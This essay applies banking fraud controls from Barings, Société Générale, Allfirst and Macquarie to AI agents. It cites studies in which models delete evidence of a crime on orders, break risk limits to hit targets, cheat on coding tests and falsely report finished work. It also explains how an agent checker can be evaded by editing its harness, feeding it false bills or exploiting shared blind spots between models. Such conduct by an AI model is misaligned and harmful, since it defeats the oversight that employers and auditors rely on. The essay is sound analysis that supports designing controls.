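Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, for help getting around rules. When the rule was fair, the models gave usable advice in 4.2 percent of cases on average, although Grok-4 did so in 33.5 percent. When the rule was unjust or absurd, or the user had a good reason to break it, the average rose to 24.6 percent. The models could judge only from the user's account, so an employee who invented a grievance might get more help than one who admitted to wanting a larger bonus. The requests were for advice in a chat, and the models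 had no tools to break a rule themselves.

The results are worse when models have tools. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 models in charge of employee messages at a fictional bank. An employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and is left bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive orders the agent to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs, and four never obeyed. The agent's instructions told it to obey the chief executive and protect profits, and these rates come from a single scenario, so they don't carry over to ordinary office work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never deleted the messages, but it falsified die rolls on request 98 percent of the time, so a model's refusal to cover up an obvious crime is weak evidence that it would refuse to enter a false number in a ledger.

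Developers' own rules don't always prevent the actions they forbid either. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 forum post, reports that all 16 models tested in simulated workplaces took actions forbidden by their own makers' usage policies. Opus 4.8 did so in 2 percent of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79 percent.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran the closest test to the treasury example in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. They gave eight models several jobs, including managing a portfolio with a limit on how much the agent could put into one risky asset. When the user asked outright for a trade that broke the limit, none of the models made it. When the user only set a target for returns, two models broke the limit in 92 and 94 percent of cases, and two more in over 30 percent. These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action.

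If this pattern is general, it adds to the effect found with the dial. People are more willing to set a profitable goal than to order a lie, and some agents will break a limit to reach a goal even though they would refuse a direct order to break it. The evidence that the pattern is general is mixed. Across the benchmark's 828 cases, which also cover matters such as hidden fees and illegal wages, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to.

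Ling and colleagues also ran the portfolio agents for 30 periods, raising the target every ten. All eight kept to the limit during the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5 percent, while it stayed at zero in matched runs with an unchanged target. An employee who wants an agent to break a limit may need only to keep asking for better results, and a manager who sets an impossible target may unintentionally cause the same violations.

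An employee can also choose the agent. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed people the past die reports of several agents and let them pick one. As in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, participants preferred the dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 without being asked to. Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed this difference, since all three had rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas. An employer can remove this choice by deciding which model its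 staff may use.

### From 25 cents to a trading floor

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die, and nobody could lose a job over it. A trader has far more to gain and to lose, so it isn't obvious whether higher stakes would lead to more cheating or less.

The researchers could also see every roll, because the die appeared on a screen. Köbis and colleagues say this version of the task tends to make people more honest, which may be why 95 percent reported truthfully when they did the reporting themselves. This makes the dial result more striking, since most participants chose some profit over accuracy even though somebody could compare the reports with the rolls. But they had no reason to expect punishment, and the experiment didn't test how people behave when an employer keeps the records and dismisses those who cheat.

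People who lie about die rolls also tend to be dishonest elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite research linking such lies to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, and *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) adds absence from work without a reason. These links are decent evidence that the die task measures a person's honesty. They are much weaker evidence that someone who turns a dial toward profit in an experiment would misuse an AI agent at work, because they concern lies that people tell in person.

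Rogue traders don't fit the theory well. Rusnak and Kerviel repeatedly entered explicit false trades, the kind of lie most participants avoided even when instructing a machine. They didn't need to be vague with anyone. An agent would have helped them mainly by doing the clerical work and seldom refusing.

The dial experiment points to a different kind of person, someone who would never enter a false trade but would set an agent a target that honest hedging can't reach, and then not look closely at the ledger. If agents lead to more misconduct, I expect much of the increase to come from people like this. Few of them appear in the history of rogue trading because, until now, they would have had to lie themselves.

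Köbis and colleagues argue that the total amount of cheating will grow because people will delegate more often, though they acknowledge that machines may leave more evidence than human agents do. Their prediction holds only if people can gain something by cheating on the additional tasks. Every participant in the experiments could, but an employee who uses an agent to schedule meetings has almost no such opportunity. We therefore can't infer from the 85 percent who moved the dial what share of employees will falsify records. A company could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of the records its agents have created and checking them with the customers, suppliers and banks named in them.

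## Segregation of duties

Checking an agent's records achieves little if the person who instructs the agent also does the checking. Banks guard against this with segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may start, approve, record and check the same transaction. In its full form, a different person does each job, and none of them controls another. A trader agrees a deal, a manager approves it, a clerk enters it in the books, and another clerk checks it with the other party. Many banks let traders enter their own deals, so the final check matters more.

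Suppose a trader invents a sale to hide a loss. If he does all four jobs, nobody else looks at it. If somebody else does the checking, the checker can expose him with one call to the supposed buyer, so he has to persuade them to keep quiet. A colleague who refuses may report him, so the risk grows with each person he needs. If half of his colleagues would go along with him, he has an even chance of recruiting the one he needs, but only a one-in-eight chance if he needs three.

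A fraudster doesn't need an accomplice if he can fool the checker. A clerk who asks the trader about a sale, rather than the buyer, learns only what the trader chooses to say. Segregation of duties therefore forces a fraudster to find an accomplice only when the checker's evidence comes from a source he can't influence.

The checker must also be free to report what he finds. A clerk who works for the trader risks his job by doing so, which is why the Association of Corporate Treasurers recommends that front-office and back-office staff have different reporting lines.

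### Barings

Barings ignored the rule altogether in Singapore. The official British account of the collapse is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study, quotes at length. Nick Leeson had worked in settlements in London before the bank sent him to Singapore in 1992, where he became both general manager and head trader of its futures business. He therefore ran both the trading and the back office that settled it. The South China Morning Post reported that inspectors appointed by Singapore's government said this breached "a fundamental principle of internal control". According to Davis, Peter Baring, the bank's chairman, said there was no house rule about separating the two roles because it was "something so obvious you don't even think of saying it".

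Barings let Leeson carry out clients' orders and later do what it called switching, which involved futures contracts on Japan's Nikkei share index. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date, and the Nikkei contracts traded in both Singapore and Osaka. Leeson was to buy wherever the contract was cheaper and sell the same amount on the other exchange. If the index fell, the loss on one side would match the gain on the other, and the bank would keep the small difference in price. In fact he bet on the index itself, and he sold options, which Barings never allowed him to do.

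Leeson hid these trades in account 88888, which he opened in July 1992. His office's system listed it as an error account, a place for trades that staff can't match up immediately, while the exchange's system listed it as a client account. He asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports to London. It still appeared in another file that London received, but nobody there analyzed that file.

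The account also let Leeson fake profits. On January 23, 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts from one of the switching accounts at the exchange price of 17,810. Leeson had the settlements staff split such deals into smaller ones and change the prices, which in this case raised the average price in the books to 18,815. The switching account gained about ¥1.5 billion (some $15 million) on paper, and account 88888 lost the same amount. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that managers at one point believed Leeson's switching brought in over 60 percent of the revenue from Barings' derivatives business worldwide.

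Several people handled the false trades, but they all worked for Leeson. The Singapore inspectors found that "they did his bidding", according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, and the brokers who carried out the large transfers said they had only followed his instructions. Davis reported that traders on the floor knew much of the profitable business was fictitious. Any of them could have exposed him. Leeson didn't have to risk recruiting an accomplice, because he could give orders.

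Leeson's superiors disagreed about which of them was in charge of him. He answered to local managers in Singapore and to the heads of his product line elsewhere. James Bax, the regional manager, thought Leeson reported to London on trading. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, thought his own role was only administrative. Mary Walz in London said she believed a manager in Tokyo supervised Leeson's trading during the day, but the Tokyo manager said he had assumed she did. According to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994.

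London could still have caught Leeson by comparing his requests for cash with the positions he reported, but it never did. Futures exchanges require daily payments, known as margin, to cover possible losses, and Leeson asked London for this money. If London had applied the exchange's formula to his reported positions, it would have seen that he was asking for far more than they required. From November 1994 he usually asked for a round sum, half for clients and half for the bank's own trades. Treasury staff noticed that the two halves were unlikely to be equal every day, but the group treasurer blamed poor bookkeeping. In February 1995 a settlements clerk from London discovered that the Singapore office was inventing the individual figures to fit the total. By the end, Barings had advanced £760 million, more than twice its capital.

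Barings had Leeson help with inquiries into his own activities. Davis reported that managers assigned Jones and Leeson to reconcile the loans that London had supposedly made to clients. When the Singapore exchange complained on January 11, 1995, that account 88888 was about $116 million short of margin and asked for a written explanation, Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

In August 1994, the bank's own auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties: supervising the back office, signing checks, signing off the reconciliations with the exchange, and signing off those with the bank. Jones told them that Leeson would stop immediately, but Leeson kept all four duties. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, but management answered that there wasn't enough work for a full-time post. Nobody senior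 in London checked whether the changes had happened.

At the end of 1994, the hidden losses were £208 million and Barings had about £350 million of recorded capital, so the bank might have survived if it had discovered the losses then. After an earthquake struck Kobe on January 17, Japanese shares fell and Leeson bought more futures. He lost another £619 million in under two months, and the cost of closing his positions brought the final loss to £927 million.

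A separate head of the back office would probably have found the account. After Leeson fled, staff in London and Singapore identified it within hours from incomplete documents, according to Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*. But the Singapore inspectors accused two senior executives of covering up a discrepancy that outside auditors had found in January 1995, an accusation both men denied. If the inspectors were right, an independent clerk's superiors might have played down any alarm he raised that month.

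Singapore later barred the chief dealers of futures firms from running settlements. *Directors' Duties* explains that a British court disqualified three Barings directors from managing companies, and that the failures it identified included leaving Leeson in full control of both the front and back offices.

### A separation on paper

Société Générale had the separation that Barings lacked. Jérôme Kerviel's trading assistant reported to the operations division, which contained the middle and back offices, rather than to Kerviel or anyone else on the trading side. Even so, the assistant entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades.

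According to Société Générale's inspectors, an assistant helps traders with daily administration, including recording their trades, and carries out the first checks on their profits and positions. So although the organization chart separated Kerviel's assistant from Kerviel, the assistant was the first person to check entries he had made himself at Kerviel's request.

The assistant also entered corrections to the calculated profit. These were normally a few hundred thousand euros and rarely exceeded €1 million. He entered seven of more than €50 million without obtaining a valid explanation, including one of €1.5 billion in January 2008 that hid Kerviel's profit for the previous year. Normally only assistants made such corrections, but the software also let traders make them, and Kerviel entered some himself.

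The inspectors point out that Kerviel's explanations became more believable when the assistant passed them on, because the assistant seemed independent of the trading floor. The person asking may have thought two people had looked into the matter when only Kerviel had answered.

The strongest sign that the assistant knew more is an email he sent Kerviel on December 31, 2007. Its subject line included the figure €1,464,129,513, close to the €1,487 million of hidden profit that the inspectors later calculated. They concluded that nobody could have arrived at the figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. They left it to the courts to decide whether the assistant had colluded, and no court found that he had. Kerviel was the only person to stand trial, and in October 2010 a Paris court convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data.

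The control failed whether the assistant was an accomplice or merely trusted Kerviel too much. If he was an accomplice, the rule had forced Kerviel to find one, and Kerviel had succeeded. But Kerviel never needed an accomplice if the assistant, whose job was to check him, accepted his word.

Separation can also lapse when somebody leaves. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank had no replacement until April. Meanwhile, the desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly results, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading book. By the end of March he had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion.

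### When the checker is an agent

Using one AI agent to place and record orders and another to check them doesn't separate duties if the same employee writes the instructions for both. Even if the agents have different names and accounts, she can tell the second to ignore a certain supplier or to treat a missing bill as merely delayed.

She may not even have to change the instructions. Reid and colleagues explain that the software around a model, which they call the harness, may include checkpoints where the agent has to wait for approval. Anyone who can edit the harness can remove those checkpoints. If she controls the folder where the checking agent reads supplier bills, she can put false bills in it, and the agent will correctly report that the orders match the bills.

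An agent under the fraudster's control may be an even weaker safeguard than Leeson's clerks were. The clerks could have talked to the London office or refused his instructions, and human agents usually did refuse in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. An employee who can choose which model does the checking can avoid the models that refuse.

A checking agent that someone other than the trader controls can examine every entry instead of a sample, and the trader can't threaten it or promise it a promotion. But if it accepts an explanation from the person it is checking, it can make the mistake that Kerviel's assistant may have made. For example, an employee could write in the comment field of a false entry that her manager had approved it by phone. The agent should have to get the approval from the manager, just as a clerk should telephone the buyer.

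### Shared blind spots

Even when different people control two agents, the agents may overlook the same things. Suppose each misses a fraction p of false entries. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p × p, or p². At the other extreme, both miss exactly the same entries, so the pair misses p. The difference between these extremes is p − p², which equals p(1−p). The correlation r measures how far the pair has moved from the first extreme to the second, so the fraction that both miss is:

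p² + r·p(1−p)

For checkers that each miss 10 percent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation r | Chance that the second checker misses an entry the first has missed | Share of false entries that both miss | Number missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 100 |

One checker would miss 100 of the 1,000. Adding a second checker whose errors are unrelated to the first's would cut that to 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two together would miss 55, and if the second is an exact copy of the first, they would still miss all 100.

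A company may therefore do better with a less accurate checker. Suppose it replaces the second agent with a clerk or a simple program that misses 20 percent of false entries, twice as many as the agent did, but whose misses are unrelated to the first agent's. Then 2 percent of false entries would get past both (0.1 × 0.2). The original pair would do as well only if the correlation between their misses were below about 0.11.

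Studies suggest that different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. However, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so buying the second checker from another company may help less than one would hope.

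Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges of other models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. If this trend has continued, a company that upgrades both of its agents may reduce p while increasing r.

The 60 percent measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. We can't use it as r in the formula, because r depends on how often both are wrong on the same entries. The models in these studies were also answering test questions and judging answers, not looking for false supplier bills. The studies are good evidence that r is above zero for many pairs of models, but a company would have to measure r for its own agents, for example by planting a few hundred false entries and counting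 how many each agent misses and how many both miss.

A test with planted false entries would still overestimate how often the checkers catch deliberate fraud, because the formula assumes a random mix of easy and hard entries, while a fraudster picks hard ones. If she can use the same model as the checker, she can try versions of a false bill on it until one passes, and then enter that version. Two checkers on the same model would then probably both accept it, even if each catches 90 percent of ordinary false bills.

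### Who can change what

Separation between agents therefore depends on who controls them. A company can find out by listing everyone who can change three things:

- **Instructions**, including the agent's memory, its choice of model and the documents it relies on
- **Permissions**, such as the accounts it can use and the amounts it can spend
- **Logs**, including the reports that managers see

Anyone who can change any of these for both the acting agent and the checking agent can get around the check, no matter how many agents there are. The person who directs the acting agent also should not be able to alter its logs. Leeson could keep account 88888 from London by having it taken out of the daily report, so he didn't need to falsify the account itself.

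A company will often have a system administrator who can change everything. Corporate treasurers have faced this problem with ordinary software. A panel, reported in The Treasurer (2011), recommended two administrators for a treasury system so that nobody can set up or change a user profile alone. A company could require the same for an agent's instructions and permissions, and keep the logs in a system that neither administrator can edit. The two administrators could still collude, but a dishonest one would have to risk asking the other.

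Small teams will find it hard to separate duties. According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers, some companies say they are too small or have too little work to do it, and Barings' management reportedly told its auditors the same. This was a terrible argument at Barings, because the office said to have too little work for another manager was receiving hundreds of millions of pounds. It is a better argument for a firm with two people in its finance department, where a full-time checker might cost more than any fraud the firm is likely to suffer. Most of the audience at the treasurers' discussion complained that internal auditors were good at pointing out the risk but otherwise unhelpful.

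Agents are likely to make the problem more common. They let one person do work that used to need several, which leaves fewer colleagues to notice anything odd. A second agent is cheap, but it doesn't replace those colleagues as a check unless somebody else controls it. A small firm doesn't need to separate every duty. The owner or an outside accountant could approve payments above a certain size and changes to the agents, and receive statements directly from the bank. That would take perhaps a few hours a month.

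In the treasury example, the analyst could keep using her agent to place and record hedges, but a colleague in accounting who doesn't report to her would control the checking agent. That agent would get the supplier bills from the purchasing department, not from the analyst's ledger, and would find €10 million of bills against €40 million of purchases. To hide the other €30 million, the analyst would have to recruit the accountant, get somebody in purchasing to supply false bills, or deceive one of them. If she had set up both agents herself, she could have hidden it within a few hours without involving anyone else.

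## Records that nobody checks independently

A separate checker can still be fooled if every document comes from the person being checked. A record proves something only if someone other than its author can test it against a fact the author can't change. If a trader records a sale to another bank, the entry alone proves only that someone typed it. A checker can compare the entry with the other bank's books and see whether the payment arrives on the due date.

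Confirmation and reconciliation, the two usual tests, catch different problems. Suppose a bank's books list 100 trades, two of them invented, and leave out three real ones. Confirming all 100 with the buyers exposes the two invented trades, because the supposed buyers have never heard of them. It misses the three omitted trades, because they aren't on the list. Reconciling the books with a complete list from the exchange exposes all five.

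Reconciliation works only if the second record comes from an independent source. If a clerk copies the trader's figures into another spreadsheet, the two will match even if those figures are false. Checks also have to happen while the false entry exists. A trader who knows that staff check on the last day of the month can delete the entry the day before and put it back the day after.

### Trades with nobody

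Jérôme Kerviel relied heavily on timing, cancelling his fictitious trades before anyone confirmed or settled them and replacing them with new ones. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that hid the risk of his real positions and the gains or losses building up on them. Another 115 were of the SolarWorld type, in which a fake purchase and a fake sale at different prices created a false profit or loss. The inspectors also found at least nine false provisions, which are corrections to calculated profit. His assistant sometimes entered provisions for him.

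The inspectors listed the supposed counterparty for each of the 947 trades. Grouping their figures shows that the bank could rarely have asked an outsider to confirm the trade.

| Counterparty in the booking system | Fictitious trades | Why no outsider exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the field was blank | 358 | The entry named nobody to ask |
| A placeholder such as "pending" | 385 | The trade counted toward risk but never reached the back office's systems |
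| A subsidiary of the bank | 202 | The bank didn't confirm internal trades, and compared the two sets of books only once a month |
| Deutsche Bank | 2 | The bank confirmed trades with a late start date only a few days before that date |

Only two of the 947 named another bank. The inspectors warn that their list may be incomplete and that a few of the blank entries may have been real typing mistakes. The placeholders also had honest uses, for instance when a client's details weren't yet in the database. (UBS later had a problem with internal trades too, because a trader there could record just one side of them.)

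The false provisions lasted for days or weeks because staff checked provisions only at the end of the month. One, for €343.5 million, was on the books from August 21, 2007, until Kerviel cancelled it on August 31.

According to the inspectors, staff mostly carried out the checks the bank's procedures required, but the procedures left a lot out. The bank had no checks on cancelled or modified trades, trades with a deferred start date, trades with placeholder counterparties, positions with a large nominal value (the full value of whatever the trades cover), or provisions during the month. The inspectors thought the missing checks would probably have exposed the fraud.

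That is a judgment in hindsight, and Kerviel varied his methods enough that he might have got around some of the new checks. A check on cancelled trades would have been the hardest to avoid, because whatever counterparty or start date he chose, he had to cancel every fake trade before somebody asked another bank about it.

### How €49 billion disappears from a risk report

Kerviel's manager did check that the desk's net position stayed within its risk limit of €125 million. The software calculated this position by subtracting sales from purchases. In January 2008, Kerviel held €49 billion of index futures, a long position that would gain if share prices rose. Suppose he also recorded fictitious sales of €48.95 billion, a short position that would gain if prices fell. The software would then show a net position of €50 million, which is within the limit.

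| | Position | Result if the index falls 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real futures | +€49.00 billion | −€490 million |
| Fictitious sales | −€48.95 billion | +€489.5 million |
| Net figure in the software | +€0.05 billion | −€0.5 million |

On a bad day, the manager sees a position of €50 million, well within the limit, and a loss of €500,000. The bank has actually lost €490 million, because nobody will pay it for the fictitious sales.

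The gross figure, which adds the two positions regardless of direction, would be €97.95 billion, or almost 800 times the limit. That would have been a good reason to ask about the trades, but not proof of fraud, because a desk that honestly hedges its clients' purchases can also have a large gross position and a small net one.

Real futures, unlike fictitious ones, also require margin payments, and as at Barings, the trader couldn't remove this evidence. Fimat, the subsidiary that cleared Société Générale's futures trades, sent the bank a daily statement of the deposits due on each account, and one of those accounts served only Kerviel's main trading book. From April 2007 his trading accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division owed to Fimat's Frankfurt office, and for as much as 60 percent in early November. The team that covered the deposits looked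 only at the total and didn't know that one account belonged to a single trading book.

The back office reconciled the amounts Fimat claimed with the bank's accounting system, and they matched because the real futures were in both. Nobody compared those amounts with the tiny net position on the desk's risk report, which they didn't match. A reconciliation can be done correctly and still miss a fraud if it compares the wrong records.

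After the discovery, inspectors compared the positions in the trading software with those held by the depositaries, the outside institutions that kept the contracts. They found 24 fictitious futures trades on the books for January 18, 2008. By then Kerviel could no longer cancel and replace entries.

The bank discovered the fraud by asking a supposed counterparty to confirm its trades. In early January, at Kerviel's request, the bank had changed the counterparty of eight fictitious trades from a subsidiary to an outside firm. Control staff accepted a forged document from him as confirmation, and one of them later wrote that the team had "received the confirmations". When other staff kept asking about the trades, Kerviel named a different counterparty and forged a document from that firm as well. On Saturday, January 19, the bank telephoned the firm directly instead of going through Kerviel,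 and learned that the trades didn't exist.

### Options that nobody telephoned about

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade, but a back-office employee didn't confirm the invented pairs of options described earlier. John Rusnak had apparently argued that there was no need, because no cash moved. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group considered the bank's failure to confirm every trade the most critical lapse in the case.

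The argument left out the option that stayed on the books, but accepting it spared the employee from having to telephone Asia in the middle of the night. He said that more senior colleagues had approved the exception at a meeting in early 2000. The investigators couldn't get any of the supposed participants to confirm this, and the practice had started well before then.

The employee's supervisor found two unconfirmed trades in December 2001. He says he ordered the employee to confirm them and all similar trades, while the employee remembers being told only to look into it. On January 30, 2002, the supervisor learned that the employee still wasn't confirming such trades and had the employee telephone the counterparties to 12 of them that night. The counterparties he reached either had no such options on their books or didn't trade that kind of option at all.

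Rusnak then supplied 12 written confirmations, which he had made on his own computer with counterfeit logos. The back-office staff thought they looked bogus and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. That would have been the right decision even if the forgeries had been perfect, because a confirmation that passes through the trader is not independent of him.

The staff could have become suspicious without calling anyone. The two options in each pair had the same premium even though they expired weeks apart, and a longer option should normally cost more. The shorter one also expired unused, although using it would have made the holder a profit. Allfirst had no report listing options that expired on the day they began, so nobody looked at them.

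Rusnak also influenced the exchange rates that Allfirst used to value his trades. The rates came from Reuters, but they passed through his personal computer before reaching the database that the middle and back offices used. A risk assessment analyst discovered this in the summer of 2000 and wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". When she asked why the back office didn't get the rates directly, a colleague replied that Allfirst wouldn't pay $10,000 for a separate feed.

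In the spring of 2001, she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, took their figures from his computer, bypassing Reuters. Allfirst didn't fix this until October. Internal auditors tested only the current rates and were reassured when these matched an independent source. Specialists from the parent bank later established that he had manipulated earlier prices. He seems to have stopped in April 2001, around the time the analysts got the spreadsheet.

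A separate rate feed wouldn't have exposed the invented options. But Rusnak used the false rates to stay within his loss limit, so with accurate rates Allfirst might have had to stop his trading, or at least examine it, much earlier.

### What a sample can find

Allfirst's auditors had come close to finding the invented options in August 2000. They sampled 25 transactions to check whether the back office had properly confirmed them. Most were exchange-traded products, for which the risk of a false confirmation was fairly low. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine, although about half of the 63 currency options on the books at the time were invented.

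With half of the options false, checking one gave the auditors an even chance of finding a fake. The chance of checking five and finding only genuine ones would have been about ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32. The chance of catching at least one fake is the remainder:

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32 ≈ 97%

The auditors didn't need a larger sample. They could have replaced four of the exchange-traded products with currency options and still checked 25 transactions.

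Finding a false entry is much harder when most entries are genuine. Suppose a company's agents record 10,000 actions in a month, ten of the entries are false, and an auditor tests 100 entries at random. Each false entry has a 1 percent chance of being in the sample, so the auditor has about a 90.4 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing all ten. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to test about 2,600 entries.

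These figures apply only if he recognizes every false action he tests. If he tests actions by reading the agent's explanations, and believes false explanations half the time, his chance of success drops to about 5 percent.

The auditor is far more likely to catch a false action if he knows where to look. Suppose all ten false actions are among 200 that somebody later amended. If he takes his 100 from that group, he has a better than 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one. But a fraudster who learns how the auditor chooses can keep false actions out of the group. The auditor should therefore spend most of his time on the riskiest actions but test some of the others at random.

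### Controls that left the work to each other

Macquarie had most of the controls that would have helped at Société Générale, including a review of cancelled and amended trades. In June 2020, after mounting losses, Travis Klein's supervisors told him to reduce the risk in his freight trading. According to the FCA, he recorded fictitious trades to make it look as though he had reduced it, then recorded more to hide his losses. He recorded 426 fictitious trades in 20 months and got past three controls.

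The first was the daily reconciliation with data from the exchanges, which should have flagged all of Klein's fictitious trades because no exchange had a record of them. It flagged some of the early ones. But it left out trades with a future clearing date, so Klein gave his fictitious trades a future date and kept postponing it.

The second control was the daily check on reported profit. Product control staff had to ask about backdated trades only if together they changed the profit by more than $50,000. Two weeks before his first fictitious trade, Klein asked the staff what the threshold was, and they told him. He could then keep the total change below it by recording trades that offset one another.

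The third was the independent check on market prices. Macquarie's valuation team was supposed to get quotes from brokers itself or test any that traders supplied. It accepted 73 quotes from Klein, who had falsified at least 46 of them.

The remaining check was the review of cancelled, amended and backdated trades. Whenever Klein moved a clearing date, the booking system recorded an amendment. Between June 2020 and December 2021, he accounted for 9,269 of the 13,311 such entries on his desk, or 70 percent. His total includes legitimate trades, but it made him an obvious outlier.

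Nobody noticed, because Macquarie had exempted this kind of trade from the review. The FCA explains that until May 2021 the weekly summary sent to supervisors left out futures cleared through an exchange. After that, the software included them in the data but automatically marked them as explained, on the reasoning that the daily reconciliation already covered them. But the reconciliation skipped trades with future clearing dates, so neither control covered Klein's trades. Supervisors also received the underlying data, but it ran to thousands of lines, and the summary didn't show how many entries each trader had made.

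Macquarie knew about some of these weaknesses before Klein started. Two external reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, had criticized its controls against unauthorized trading. In February 2020 its own auditors pointed out that supervisors had no analysis of trends in amended trades. The bank set up a project to fix the problems but gave it few dedicated staff and no clear overall plan. The FCA concluded that the bank would probably have caught Klein much earlier if it had done this work properly. That seems right, because a count of amendments per trader would have put him at the top.

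### When the agent writes the report

An AI agent often does the work and also writes the account of it. Relying on that account is much like auditing Allfirst by asking Rusnak which of his options were real.

The agent may even be able to change its own log. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's instructions, long-term memory and daily logs in ordinary files. The agents could modify all of these files, including the daily logs, which the paper describes as append-only, a term that normally means existing entries can't be changed or removed. An employee who controls such an agent could tell it to delete an embarrassing line, or open the file and delete the line herself.

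More often, managers read the agent's summary instead of the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how far such summaries can be trusted. The researchers gave 12 models five jobs reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files would fit in the model's working memory at once, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

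Agents didn't cover all the files in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports among these runs ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

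The 67.9 percent comes directly from the record of what each agent opened, but the 80.4 percent is somewhat less certain because another model judged what each report claimed. The result is still a reason for concern for anyone who relies on summaries, because the researchers had asked the agents to explain what they had covered and hadn't pressured them to lie.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' experiences, found the same problem outside the laboratory. In 679 (10.3 percent) of the reports it classified, an agent had misrepresented what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, even though it had reported changing it. People are more likely to write about agents that fail, so 10.3 percent isn't the share of all tasks in which agents misrepresent their work.

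*MCAIR* (2026) offers a definition that makes the comparison with bank records exact. Let the report score 1 if it says or strongly implies that the agent finished the task, and 0 otherwise. Let the execution record, the list of steps the agent took and their results, score 1 if it supports that conclusion. The report is unfaithful when

report score > execution score

which can happen only when the first is 1 and the second is 0. A reconciliation clerk would call that a break.

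Even an accurate log of an agent's steps may not show whether they worked. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told an agent named Ash a secret (a made-up password) and asked it to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the email still there. A log would have correctly recorded the wipe, but only the mailbox could show that the email hadn't been deleted.

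The same thing happens in routine work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had put the code in the wrong place, so the request it was supposed to update still lacked the changes. A reviewer who looked at the test results would have seen nothing wrong.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer service agents told simulated customers with what was in the database afterwards. In one example, an agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no refund. When agents failed a task, they falsely claimed success 45 percent of the time in the airline cases and 47 percent of the time in the retail cases.

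The figure was only 3 percent in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, for instance on a phone. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can check the result. But the telecom tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani wants to see more such settings before concluding that independent checking is the cause.

The agents in these studies misreported their work even though nobody had told them to deceive. An employee who has had an agent enter false records can therefore say that it told her everything was in order, and she may well have a message from it saying so. She can also have the agent write the summaries her manager reads and ask it to leave things out. The error rates above don't measure how often an agent would comply with that request.

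### Asking someone else

Outside confirmation is the best available remedy because it can expose even a convincing false record. To confirm an agent's report, a checker looks for the result where it should exist. If the agent reports a payment, the checker gets a statement directly from the bank. If it reports a new order, the checker asks the customer, using contact details that didn't come from the agent or its principal.

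Such checks take much less work with software than they did at Allfirst. A program can compare every payment with the bank's data overnight, without anyone having to phone Tokyo in the early hours. But the program needs its own access to the bank. If it reads a file that the agent downloaded, the agent could have altered that file, just as Rusnak could alter the spreadsheet on his computer.

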